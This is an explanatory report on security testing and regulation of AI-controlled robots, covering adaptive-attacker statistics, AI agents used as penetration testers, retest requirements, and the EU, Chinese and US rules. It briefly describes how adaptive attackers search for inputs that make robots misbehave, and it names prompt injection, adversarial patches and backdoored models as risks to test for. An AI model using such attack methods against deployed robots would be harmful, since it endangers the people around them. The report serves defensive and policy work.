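The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 failed attempts, the upper bound is 1%. If one of the 300 had succeeded, the bound would be about 1.6%.

If 1,000 robots each faced one attempt a day, a one per cent success rate would mean ten successful attacks a day. To show with the same confidence that the fleet would suffer no more than one successful attack a year on average, testers would need about 1.1 million attempts without a success. At two minutes each, these would take one robot more than four years of continuous testing. Simulation is faster, but its results are informative only as far as it resembles a real corridor. A maker therefore cannot rely on testing alone to protect against the worst kinds of harm.

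The calculation also assumes that the 300 attempts are independent. Suppose the testers printed ten signs and showed each of them 30 times in the same light. If each sign either always works or never does, the 300 showings count as only ten attempts, and the upper bound is about 26%. Varying the wording, position and lighting gives far more information than repeating the same trial.

The assumption that attempts are independent fails against an adaptive attacker, who uses each failure to choose the next attempt. If one input in 10,000 makes a robot misbehave, 300 random tries will miss it 97% of the time. An attacker who tries each input only once will find it after about 5,000 tries on average. If every failure reveals which half of the remaining inputs to search, 14 tries are enough. The same input will then work every time, on every robot with the same software.

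The bound of 3/n was correct for random inputs in this example, but real attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Tests should therefore include attackers who know the defences and can revise their attacks, and testers should report how many tries these attackers needed for their first success. If they never succeeded, the result applies only to attackers with similar skill, information and time.

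### AI systems as testers

AI agents can now do part of this work. On the university network, Lin and colleagues also tested ARTEMIS, their own system in which one AI model directs others. The better version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The scoring rewarded difficult and serious findings. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

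The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals. Only 55% of the findings from another version of ARTEMIS, built on GPT-5, were correct, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. The agents also struggled with graphical interfaces. All of them used models from 2025, and newer models may have less trouble with both.

The main evidence on robots comes from a study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues of three consumer robots: a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. Their AI tool, working with a human operator, helped find 38 security flaws. They report that this took about 7 hours and estimate that human experts would have needed 33.

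The speed gain is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that the times were not controlled measurements, and most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the tool. They also report that an outside human team examined the exoskeleton in about 5 hours with similar results, far less than the "months of specialized security research" mentioned in the study's summary. The study gives no rate of false findings. The researchers rated the severity of the flaws themselves, did not apply for CVE numbers, and could not reproduce one finding after seeing it once.

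The tool found missing login requirements, default passwords, unsigned updates, and a shared login that gave access to a server with 267 connected lawnmowers. Makers could have found all of these flaws with conventional security checks. The exoskeleton's maker told the researchers that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

Finding flaws faster makes more work for the people who must check and repair them. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) says Linus Torvalds complained in May 2026 that people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws in Linux. The code-hosting company GitHub now requires a working demonstration with every report. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that on 1 October Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws, after a sharp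 rise in invalid ones.

Many of the reports are now correct, which makes the workload harder to reduce. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, now receive about 70 security reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data transfer program curl, estimated in the spring that 15% to 16% of curl's incoming reports were confirmed vulnerabilities and another 30% were lesser bugs, Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* reports.

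The largest set of figures comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic's models search open-source software for flaws. By 2 November 2026, they had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws counted before anyone has checked them (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck examined the 7,349 findings in Anthropic's public register and counted 5,276 valid findings, 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Developers had fixed 217, or about 4% of the valid ones. The article understates the repair rate by comparing the fixes with all 37,966 candidates, many of which may not be flaws.

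Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its checked findings are correct. But Stenberg reviewed 34 of the 45 vulnerabilities that its scanner had reported in curl and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. He confirmed six as low in severity. The two results measure different things. For its figure, Anthropic relies on outside security firms to confirm findings, and it counts a confirmed bug as correct even if the software's developers later decide that it lies outside their threat model. The curl reports apparently did not get that check. *curl on OSS-Scanner* notes that curl's developers had asked for the reports and that Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low in severity.

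Vulnerabilities in curl are also hard to find because so many people have already looked for them. Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had found just one there in the spring (*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). An AI tester would probably find more in a robot maker's code, which far fewer people have examined. The maker should still require a working demonstration of each flaw and set aside time for checking. At two hours per report, 45 reports would take one engineer more than two weeks. The AI tester also has to work in a closed environment, given what happened when such environments failed in 2026.

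### When a change makes earlier results invalid

A test result applies only to the exact combination of hardware, firmware, model, settings and cloud services tested. When any of these changes, the maker has to find every result that the change could affect, including those for parts that seem unrelated. For example, a new speech model may use more processor time and delay the messages that keep the robot from walking into a wall.

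| Change | Results that may no longer hold | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model or standing instructions | Red teaming, hardware trials and measured delays | Earlier attacks plus new ones; hardware trials; timing under full load |
| New or moved sensor | Tests with patches and false signals; alarm thresholds; stopping distances | Sensor attacks; false alarm rate; stop trials |
| New firmware or software library | Firmware analysis, fuzzing and penetration tests of every part that uses it | Check of the bill of materials; fuzzing of changed parts; all earlier successful attacks; timing |
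| New tool or permission for an agent | Threat model, penetration test and prompt injection results | Threat model; attacks through the new connection; red teaming |
| Change to the maker's cloud service | Tests of pairing, updates and remote control | Penetration test of the service with a real robot |
| New workplace or group of users | Threat model, false alarm rates and hardware trials | Threat model; hardware trials in the new surroundings |
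| Newly published attack, robot unchanged | Design review of the part concerned | The new attack, adapted to the robot |

Cloud services are easy to forget because they can change without any update to the robot. Unitree's new ownership check made one attack on the G1 EDU much harder, but a careless change to the cloud service could undo that. A robot that uses another company's AI model over the internet has the same problem, so the robot's maker should have the right to stay on a fixed version of the model until it has tested the next one.

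No maker can repeat the full test programme for every release. If the programme takes six weeks and updates come every two weeks, the testers will never catch up. Makers can instead turn every successful attack into an automatic test that runs on each release, and bring human testers back for new models, new sensors and new ways of connecting to the robot.

Makers have less time to roll out security repairs, because attackers can compare the old and new software to work out what was fixed. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that an Anthropic model turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, at about $2,000 each. A maker should therefore finish the retest before it publishes a repair, then install the repair on every robot as quickly as it safely can.

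### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer, whether a buyer, an insurer or an authority, rarely has time to repeat the tests. The maker should supply:

- the hashes of the firmware, model and settings that the testers examined, so that the reviewer can compare them with those of the robot on sale
- the threat model, including the attacks that the maker decided to leave out and its reasons
- the testers' names, who paid them, how long they worked, and what access and documents they had
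- the number of attempts for each kind of attack, including failures and trials that the testers abandoned, with the original logs and a sample of videos
- the longest delays and the rate of false alarms with all defences running
- every flaw that remains open, with the name of the person who accepted the risk and a date for the repair
- the retest result for each repaired flaw, from someone other than the engineer who repaired it

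The reviewer should also choose a few tests and watch someone repeat them, preferably on a robot bought from a shop, since a maker can prepare a test unit with special care.

Buyers can do some checks themselves. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an article from the Czech robotics and computing institute CIIRC, recommends recording a robot's network traffic when it first starts, listing every service it runs, and then allowing only approved connections. The institute notes that nobody has yet repeated the published G1 findings at scale across firmware versions, so a buyer can't assume that a new robot behaves like the one in the studies. The recording should also be long enough to catch infrequent traffic. Ten minutes would catch two of the status reports that the G1 sends every five minutes, but would probably miss anything a robot sends only once a week.

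## Standards, certificates and market rules for robots in Europe and China

A robot's maker usually decides how to test it, unless a customer, a standard or a law sets requirements. Standards are technical documents that committees of engineers write and makers may choose to follow. Laws bind everyone who sells in a territory, but they often specify only the required result and leave the method to standards. In the European Union, a conformity assessment establishes whether a product meets the legal requirements. An outside body carries out the assessment for some products, but for most machines the maker does it alone, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark.

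### What a robot certificate covers

ISO 10218-1:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. An assessor reads the maker's risk assessment and circuit diagrams, checks that the emergency stop, protective stop and speed limits work, and looks for single faults that could disable them. The 2025 edition added cybersecurity, but only where an attack could make the robot unsafe.

ISO 10218-1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine, because an arm can't do useful work until someone adds a gripper and gives it a task. ISO 10218-2 covers the finished installation. A certificate for the arm therefore doesn't cover what a customer later puts in the gripper, such as a knife.

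IEC 62443 is a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-2 covers individual components, such as a robot's controller. The assessor checks who can log in, what each user may do, whether the component protects its software and data, how it restricts data flows, how it records attacks, and whether it keeps working under overload. The requirements depend on the security level, which describes the attacker that the component should withstand.

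| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes a breach casually or by accident |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | A deliberate attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation |

At level 1, a controller must accept updates and check at start-up that its software is intact. From level 2, it must also verify that the software and every update come from the maker. A controller with a level 1 certificate could therefore install a forged update. The certified level also applies only if the component is configured correctly, so an owner who keeps a default password gets much less protection than the certificate indicates.

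Robots from DOBOT and Techman, two makers of collaborative arms, received certificates in 2026. A buyer should check which standard a certificate is for, which model and firmware the certifier examined and, for IEC 62443-4-2, which security level the product reached. An IEC 62443-4-1 certificate covers the maker's development process, not a particular robot.

Neither ISO 10218-1 nor IEC 62443-4-2 tests the learned model. ISO 10218-1 covers whether the safety functions work regardless of the movement the robot's program requests. IEC 62443-4-2 requires a component to check the format and content of its inputs, but a photograph of an adversarial poster would pass because it is a valid image. A robot arm could hold both certificates and still freeze whenever a printed adversarial patch came into view. Leaving the model untested is defensible where a working speed limit prevents injury, but not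 where the robot can make harmful mistakes at a permitted speed.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Annex III lists the safety requirements for machines, and two of its sections deal with attacks.

Section 1.1.9 is about "protection against corruption", meaning unwanted changes to hardware, software or data. It requires that:

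- connecting another device, directly or remotely, does not lead to a hazardous situation
- the maker identifies the software and data that safety depends on and protects them against accidental and intentional changes
- the machine can show at any time which software it needs to operate safely
- the machine collects evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, whether legitimate or not.

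Section 1.2.1 covers control systems. Where the circumstances and risks call for it, they must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". Neither the operator nor the machine may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A log of interventions and new safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. Machines whose behaviour evolves must also stay within a defined task and space, and keep data on their safety-related decisions for a year.

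Nearly all of these rules require long-established measures. A maker could hardly defend the default password on the MiR100's safety controller under them, because researchers published an attack using it in 2019. Attacks that nobody has yet demonstrated are harder to judge, because the regulation doesn't define how speculative an attack can be and still count as "foreseeable". Both sections cover only safety, so they don't apply to secret filming.

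The general requirements are hard to apply to balancing robots. After a normal stop, a machine must cut the power to its motors, which would make a humanoid fall. The regulation allows a stop with the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stop. But an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a power failure or lost network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. If the state of the art does not allow full compliance, the maker must come as close as possible. ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for balancing robots, may eventually define how close that must be.

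Some humanoids may fall outside the regulation. It exempts machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, and household appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. It is debatable whether a humanoid that folds laundry counts as a household appliance.

### When an outside body must assess the robot

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a maker can assess most machines itself. The exceptions are in Annex I, whose strictest group includes safety components, and systems built into machines, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". For these, the maker must involve a notified body, an outside assessor authorised by a member state.

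The maker can choose among three procedures. The notified body can examine the design and a specimen, and the maker then ensures that later units match the specimen. It can instead approve and supervise the maker's whole quality system, or check every unit. If the learned system is built into a machine, the notified body assesses only that system, and the maker assesses the rest of the robot.

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that the maker trains in advance and then freezes. Many robots use such models, whose weights never change in use. Some of the wording suggests that they are exempt. For example, the risk assessment must cover hazards that will arise from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour after sale, and a frozen model has no such evolution. But the regulation reserves the strictest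 group for serious risks where, among other reasons, standards are missing or methods of risk assessment are uncertain, and both reasons apply to frozen neural networks too.

What the model does also matters. A vision-language-action model that picks up boxes does not perform a safety function if ordinary code limits the arm's speed. A learned balance controller is a harder case. If it has to bring the robot to a protective stop, as the G1's own software did in Ding and colleagues' work cell, it helps perform a safety function.

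A maker can avoid the outside assessment by keeping learned models out of its safety functions. The rule sensibly encourages this, since it is usually the safer design. But a maker can also avoid the assessment by interpreting "self-evolving" narrowly, without making the robot any safer.

Anyone who changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan takes on the maker's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine needs further protective measures as a result. A warehouse that installs its own AI model on a robot could take on these duties. The maker's planned updates do not count as such a change, but the robots it continues to sell must still meet the requirements.

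### EN 50742, the missing standard

The law does not specify how to protect a machine against corruption, so CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, began work on a standard for this, EN 50742, in summer 2024. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, an article from a consultancy that sells software for CE marking, reported on 5 October 2026 that the final draft had gone to the national standards bodies for a formal vote. Even if the standard is approved, makers who follow it will be presumed to meet the law only once the EU has published a reference to it in its Official Journal.

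The maker first lists the software, data and connections on which each safety function depends. It then considers how exposed they are, how capable an attacker would have to be, and how much time the attacker would have. These factors determine the safety-related security level, which ranges from SRSL0 for fully isolated systems to SRSL3 for those where a successful attack is highly likely. The speed limit of a robot on a warehouse's Wi-Fi would need stronger protection than the same limit on an arm without a network connection. Makers that already use IEC 62443 can follow parts 3-3, 4-1 and 4-2 of that series instead, so work towards an IEC 62443 certificate also helps with the Machinery Regulation.

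CENELEC's draft *Safety of machinery* (2025), released for comment in December 2025, covers a machine's connections to outside services but not the services themselves, so it would not have covered the missing ownership check in Unitree's cloud. The draft also states that "vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards". This is reasonable for a press, where the only hazard is crushing. But an intruder can make a general-purpose robot pick up a knife or open a gas tap, and a risk assessment based on the robot's normal work may not include either hazard.

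The standard protects a learned model the same way it protects any other software, by making it hard to replace or alter. According to IBF Solutions, its worked examples include a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane. The draft's table of contents has no entry on misleading a model through its camera.

### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have filled part of this gap. It requires makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and adversarial inputs. These duties were originally due to apply directly to AI safety components in machines from August 2027.

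*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, a list of product laws. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to Section A products alongside the product law, but only a few of the Act's provisions apply to Section B products, whose technical requirements have to come from the product law.

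The European Commission must therefore add such requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the member states. The rules must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, which they can extend to four, so the Commission should adopt the rules by early April 2028.

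The argument for the change is that one machine should not need two sets of paperwork. A vision system that detects people near a robot, for example, could have come under both laws. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, says that a maker should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The law firm Cooley also considers the overlap resolved.

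The overlap may have been smaller than this suggests. According to the explanatory recitals of the amending regulation, the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", and makers could already assess AI risks within their existing risk and quality systems. Machinery law has some rules on learning machines, such as the limits on task and movement space, but none mentions adversarial inputs or poisoned training data. Makers have to infer the duty to guard against these from the general requirement to withstand foreseeable attacks.

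The change has not removed any protection already in force. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for other products with built-in AI to 2 August 2028, which is also the deadline for the machinery rules. Those duties will start automatically, but the Commission must first write the machinery rules. If the Commission is late, no equivalent duties will apply to machines. EUROGIP points out that the effect of the reform depends on what the delegated acts contain.

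The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems may apply to few robots. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts AI in a product as high-risk only if the law covering that product requires assessment by an outside organization, known as a notified body. A maker who successfully argues that a frozen model is not "self-evolving" might avoid both that assessment and the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

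The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers nearly all products that contain software or process digital data. It applies to a robot's microphones, user accounts and stored data, even when an attack on them could not injure anyone. Unlike EN 50742, it also covers cloud services that the maker provides and the robot needs for one of its functions.

Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Lider's *Nova pravila za strojeve i uređaje*, an article in the Croatian business press, explains that a maker must report a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and send more detail within 72 hours, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The same deadlines apply to vulnerabilities that attackers are already using, including those in products sold before the act. Makers do not have to report a flaw that only researchers have demonstrated. On present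 evidence, this would exempt all the Unitree flaws described earlier.

The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. A maker must then:

- sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings
- prevent unauthorised access, protect stored and transmitted data, and collect only the data that the product needs
- keep a bill of materials for the software
- repair vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years
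- publish which products a repaired flaw affected, how serious it was and how users can fix it
- give researchers an address to which they can report flaws.

Several of these duties address failures that researchers have found in robots. A key shared by every G1 would be hard to reconcile with the duty to prevent unauthorised access. Unitree would have to explain why it needs a status report every five minutes, and owners could find out which firmware version fixes which flaw. The exoskeleton maker that refused vulnerability reports would have to accept them. Security engineers have recommended all these measures for years, and the main change is that they are now mandatory.

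Most makers will be able to assess their own products under the Cyber Resilience Act too. It requires an outside assessment mainly for certain listed products that other systems depend on for security, such as firewalls. Industrial Vehicle Technology International's *What the new cyber security regulations mean for OEMs* quotes Sylvie Mbayin of the machine supplier Danfoss, who expects work on the act to help makers meet the other EU rules as well. The first European standard supporting the act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, leaving makers less than 13 months before the full duties begin.

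### China's framework for humanoid standards

Many of the humanoids on sale come from China, where the government is trying to organise standards for the whole industry. In February 2026, a committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented a national framework of standards for humanoid robots and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that controls a physical body. Its six parts cover common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics.

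Security belongs to the last part. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the title doesn't make clear how much of this part concerns attackers. A framework of this kind is a plan for standards. It can include a planned standard on data protection or secure communication, but an assessor cannot test a robot against that standard until a committee has written it.

The framework does not bind makers. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory national standards (prefixed GB) from recommended ones (prefixed GB/T), which companies can ignore unless a law, contract or public tender requires compliance. A standard written under the framework will therefore have legal force only if the authorities make it mandatory or refer to it in a binding rule. Recommended standards can still matter a good deal in practice, for instance if a city government buys only robots that meet them.

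Other Chinese rules already bind robot makers. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities in those products to the ministry within two days of learning about them, even if no one has exploited them. A Chinese maker that also sells in Europe may therefore have to tell its own government about a flaw that it does not yet have to report to ENISA.

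### A walking robot in a European warehouse

Suppose a Chinese maker places a two-legged warehouse robot on the EU market in February 2027. It carries boxes in an area closed to the public. A vision-language-action model controls its arms, and a neural network keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a standing stop when a third-party laser scanner detects a person. Both models are frozen. The robot connects to the maker's cloud over Wi-Fi.

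| Rule | Position in February 2027 | Who assesses | What may remain untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, general requirements | In force | The maker | Attacks that the maker did not foresee |
| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving safety functions | Disputed for the frozen balance network | A notified body if the rule applies, otherwise the maker | The arm model in either case |
| Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment | In force until 11 December 2027 | Usually the maker | Attacks through signs, speech or patches |
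| AI requirements for machinery | Due by 2 August 2028 | Nobody yet | Adversarial inputs and poisoned training data |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | In force | No advance assessment | Not a test |
| Cyber Resilience Act, design and updates | Not yet in force | Nobody yet | Update support and secure default settings |
| ISO 25785-1 | Still a draft | Nobody | No agreed stop test for balancing robots |

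The maker starts with a risk assessment, which has to consider someone who gets in through the Wi-Fi and raises the robot's speed limit. The maker must protect that setting and record any change to it. If the EU has not yet published a reference to EN 50742, the maker can still use the standard as a guide, but doing so does not create a presumption that the robot complies with the law.

The maker then has to decide whether to involve a notified body. The balance network performs the protective stop, so it probably ensures a safety function, but it is unclear whether it is self-evolving. A cautious maker would ask the notified body for an assessment, while a less cautious one would record its reasoning, do its own assessment of the network and attach the CE mark. The importer must check that the maker has followed the right procedure and has the documents, but does not have to repeat the tests.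 Authorities can later demand the technical file and, if they need it to check compliance, the source code.

None of these steps requires anyone to show the robot a misleading sign, search its arm model for a backdoor or try printed patches on its camera. A careful maker might do all three because it considers such attacks foreseeable. The speed limit and the stop function would make many collisions harmless, and another maker could reasonably argue that they make these attacks harmless too. But they would not prevent harm if an attack made the robot block a fire exit or put a heavy box on an unstable shelf.

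The Cyber Resilience Act's design and update duties apply to robots sold from 11 December 2027. A robot sold earlier, for example in February 2027, does not have to meet them unless someone substantially modifies it after they take effect. A warehouse that buys early should therefore write the support period, security updates and the publication of repaired flaws into its purchase contract.

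## National security review of foreign-made robots in the United States

The main American security rule for mobile robots applies only to foreign-produced ones, whereas European product law covers any robot on the European market. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the American rule. Nearly every device that emits radio waves, even unintentionally, needs FCC authorisation before it can be imported or sold. Authorisation exists mainly to prevent radio interference, but under rules the FCC adopted in 2022, it must refuse to authorise equipment on its Covered List, a public list of products and services that American security agencies consider an unacceptable risk.

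### From named companies to whole categories

The FCC keeps the Covered List but does not choose its entries. A 2019 law requires it to add whatever the national security agencies determine poses an unacceptable risk. The first entries, in March 2021, named Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE. In December 2025, the FCC began listing whole categories of products based on where they are made, starting with drones. It added consumer routers in March 2026.

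On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination on robots. The next day, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List with immediate effect. New models of these devices can no longer obtain FCC authorisation, so nobody can import or sell them in the United States without an exemption.

The law firm summary Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* gives the legal definition. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that:

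- can move or navigate on the ground
- works at a distance from its operator, following commands, sensor data or both
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings
- has a network connection capable of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction
- depends on software, on board or remote, for its navigation, perception, data collection or remote control (a learned model's weights count as software).

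Humanoids, four-legged robots and warehouse vehicles all meet this definition. So do many robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The definition excludes connected road vehicles, rail vehicles, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and fixed industrial robots. The ban doesn't cover the Universal Robots arms that had a serious flaw in May 2026, because they don't move around.

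"Foreign-produced" covers more robots than the term suggests. It comes from the Buy American rules for government purchasing, as Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains. A robot counts as foreign unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of the cost of all its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. (K&L Gates gives 70%, but the regulation that Sidley cites sets 75%.)

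For example, if a company in Ohio spends $10,000 on components for each robot, including $4,000 on imported motors and batteries, its robots count as foreign-produced, whether the motors come from Germany or China. If it cuts the imports to $3,000 per robot, the ban no longer applies, even if a company abroad writes the robots' software and runs their update server.

### The government's reasons

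According to the determination, dependence on foreign robots creates a weakness in the supply chain that could disrupt the economy and national security, and attacks on the robots could threaten critical infrastructure and people's safety. The agencies warn that "malign actors" could use the robots' data to watch Americans or help foreign intelligence services, or could take control of the robots remotely.

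The determination cites three incidents as evidence, according to K&L Gates. In early 2026, a vulnerability gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and home maps of thousands of household robots. The second incident is UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots. The third is an April 2025 report of a possible pre-installed backdoor that allowed remote access to four-legged robots.

The first two are weaknesses that a careless maker in any country could create and a good security test could find. The third raises the question of whether a supplier deliberately kept a way in, and it is the only one that directly supports judging a robot by its supplier.

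A better argument for reviewing suppliers is that they can change a robot's software after it has been tested. The maker holds the key that signs updates, so the robot will accept new software from the maker as genuine, even the week after a penetration test. If a government then ordered the maker to collect recordings from one building, the earlier test would not have revealed it. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the G1 already sends status reports to servers in China.

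That argument justifies reviewing suppliers who might come under such pressure, but it less clearly justifies the same ban on a lawn mower from Sweden. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) calls the prohibition neutral between countries on its face but "widely understood to target technology produced in China". Sidley contrasts the prohibition with the Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, which applies only where there is a link to China or Russia and takes effect in stages by model year.

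*FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) reported that Chinese robot companies fear the ban will keep their future products out of the American market. They have a reasonable complaint about the form of the rule, because even if a maker gave every robot its own key, signed every update and passed an independent penetration test, its new models would still be on the list.

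### What stays on sale

Models that the FCC authorised before 28 July can stay on the market, and people can keep using robots they already own, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The exemption for models depends on the date of authorisation. Sidley warns that a robot already built and in a warehouse on 28 July without an authorisation is not exempt.

The ban therefore does not address flaws in authorised models. It can even favour those models, because an old model with known weaknesses stays on sale while a more secure successor needs special permission.

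The FCC also states that its action does not affect sales to the federal government or use by federal agencies. This limit is awkward for a measure based on national security, since a robot in a federal office could probably record more sensitive conversations than one in a home. Other purchasing rules may still keep foreign robots out of government buildings.

### How a maker applies for an exemption

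A maker can ask for conditional approval, which exempts a particular robot or a class of robots. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, decides alone. (For routers and drones, the Department of Homeland Security can also decide.) It must receive the application by 1 January 2028. According to Steptoe, the maker has to supply:

- its ownership structure, everyone who holds at least 5% of its equity, the nationality of its directors and executives, and any foreign government influence or funding
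- a detailed bill of materials and the country of origin of every component, the design, the software and the firmware
- the names of the organisations that own the intellectual property and provide software updates
- the places where it manufactures, assembles and tests the robot, and its reasons for not making the robot in the United States
- its dependence on each country and on any sole supplier, with plans for replacing that supplier
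- a dated plan for moving production to the United States, including investment and hiring.

Some of this information would help a security reviewer. A reviewer can't tell from a robot's firmware who owns a large minority stake in the company that signs it, and that may matter more than the results of further fuzz testing.

Steptoe's list includes no technical security test. The maker must say where it tests the robot but need not report the results. K&L Gates describes the process as closer to a manufacturing commitment than a purely technical audit. The department may still run its own tests. Approvals without an end date remain subject to "updated vetting of the products", which could cover anything from a new ownership check to a simulated attack on the firmware.

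### The first approvals

The first exemption went to Husqvarna, a Swedish company, on 9 September 2026. It covers four robotic lawn mowers, the 305v, 310v, 420v and 440v IQ, as Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* reports. ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of robots that carry goods in warehouses and factories, received an exemption on 18 September. According to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*, neither exemption has an expiry date, but each depends on the company keeping to its plan for American production.

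Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more companies that had received approvals by 26 October. Matic, Volley Automation, Vulcan Robotics and Haystack Robotics are American, and T-Robotics is South Korean. None of the first seven companies approved is Chinese. *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reported further exemptions on 18 November.

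The approval for T-Robotics covers its entire class of automated guided vehicles. That scope makes sense for a review of who owns the company and where it builds its products, but little sense for a security test.

Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports FCC figures from November that cover all the product categories together. The FCC had approved 71 companies, and its average review took 24 days, down from 40. A basic penetration test could fit into that time, since Laflamme and Peng needed seven days to find two flaws in the Go2.

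### Software updates until 2029

In December 2025, the FCC's rules on changes to authorised equipment became stricter. The maker of a product on the Covered List may no longer use the usual procedures for modifying it, even if the FCC authorised the product years earlier. Applied to robots, this restriction would have blocked security patches for machines already in people's homes.

The FCC therefore issued a waiver on the day of the listing. The waiver, announced in *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), allows authorised robots to receive software and firmware updates until at least 1 January 2029 if the updates reduce harm to consumers. These include fixes for vulnerabilities and changes that keep the robots compatible with new operating systems.

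If the waiver lapses, a robot bought in December 2028 could lose its security updates within a month. Researchers and attackers would keep finding flaws that its maker could not lawfully fix through the usual procedures. The owner's best protection would be to disconnect the robot, which would also disable any function that needs the cloud. By comparison, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will normally require at least five years of updates.

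In July 2026, the FCC proposed making such waivers permanent, in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). The permanent rules were still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

The waiver also creates a risk. If a supplier is hostile, its updates are the easiest way to attack, and minor software changes generally need no filing with the FCC. A harmful update could reach American homes by the same route as a repair. The FCC probably still made the right choice, because blocking all updates to shut out one suspect supplier would leave known flaws open to everyone. It could reduce the remaining risk by having an independent laboratory examine updates from suppliers of particular concern, though this would delay repairs.

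The waiver does not cover hardware changes. A maker that wanted to add a security chip or a separate safety controller to an authorised robot would need another exemption. Legal 500 reports that the chipmaker Intel received the first hardware waiver for robots on 22 October. That waiver allows changes to automated vehicles in Intel's factories and lasts one year, but the details of the changes are confidential.

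### Factories as a security measure

Supporters of the ban welcome its economic effects. Policy Gradients' *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots* describes the ban as primarily a national security action but also as industrial policy that gives American makers a "protected commercial market". FCC chairman Brendan Carr credits the Covered List with a surge of investment in American manufacturing. According to the FCC, companies with approvals in all categories have promised $4.4 billion and 4,700 jobs.

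Trade policy may add to the pressure. In a proclamation on 28 October, President Trump ordered trade negotiations over robots and their components and kept tariffs as an option, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026). He also considered incentives for investment in American production.

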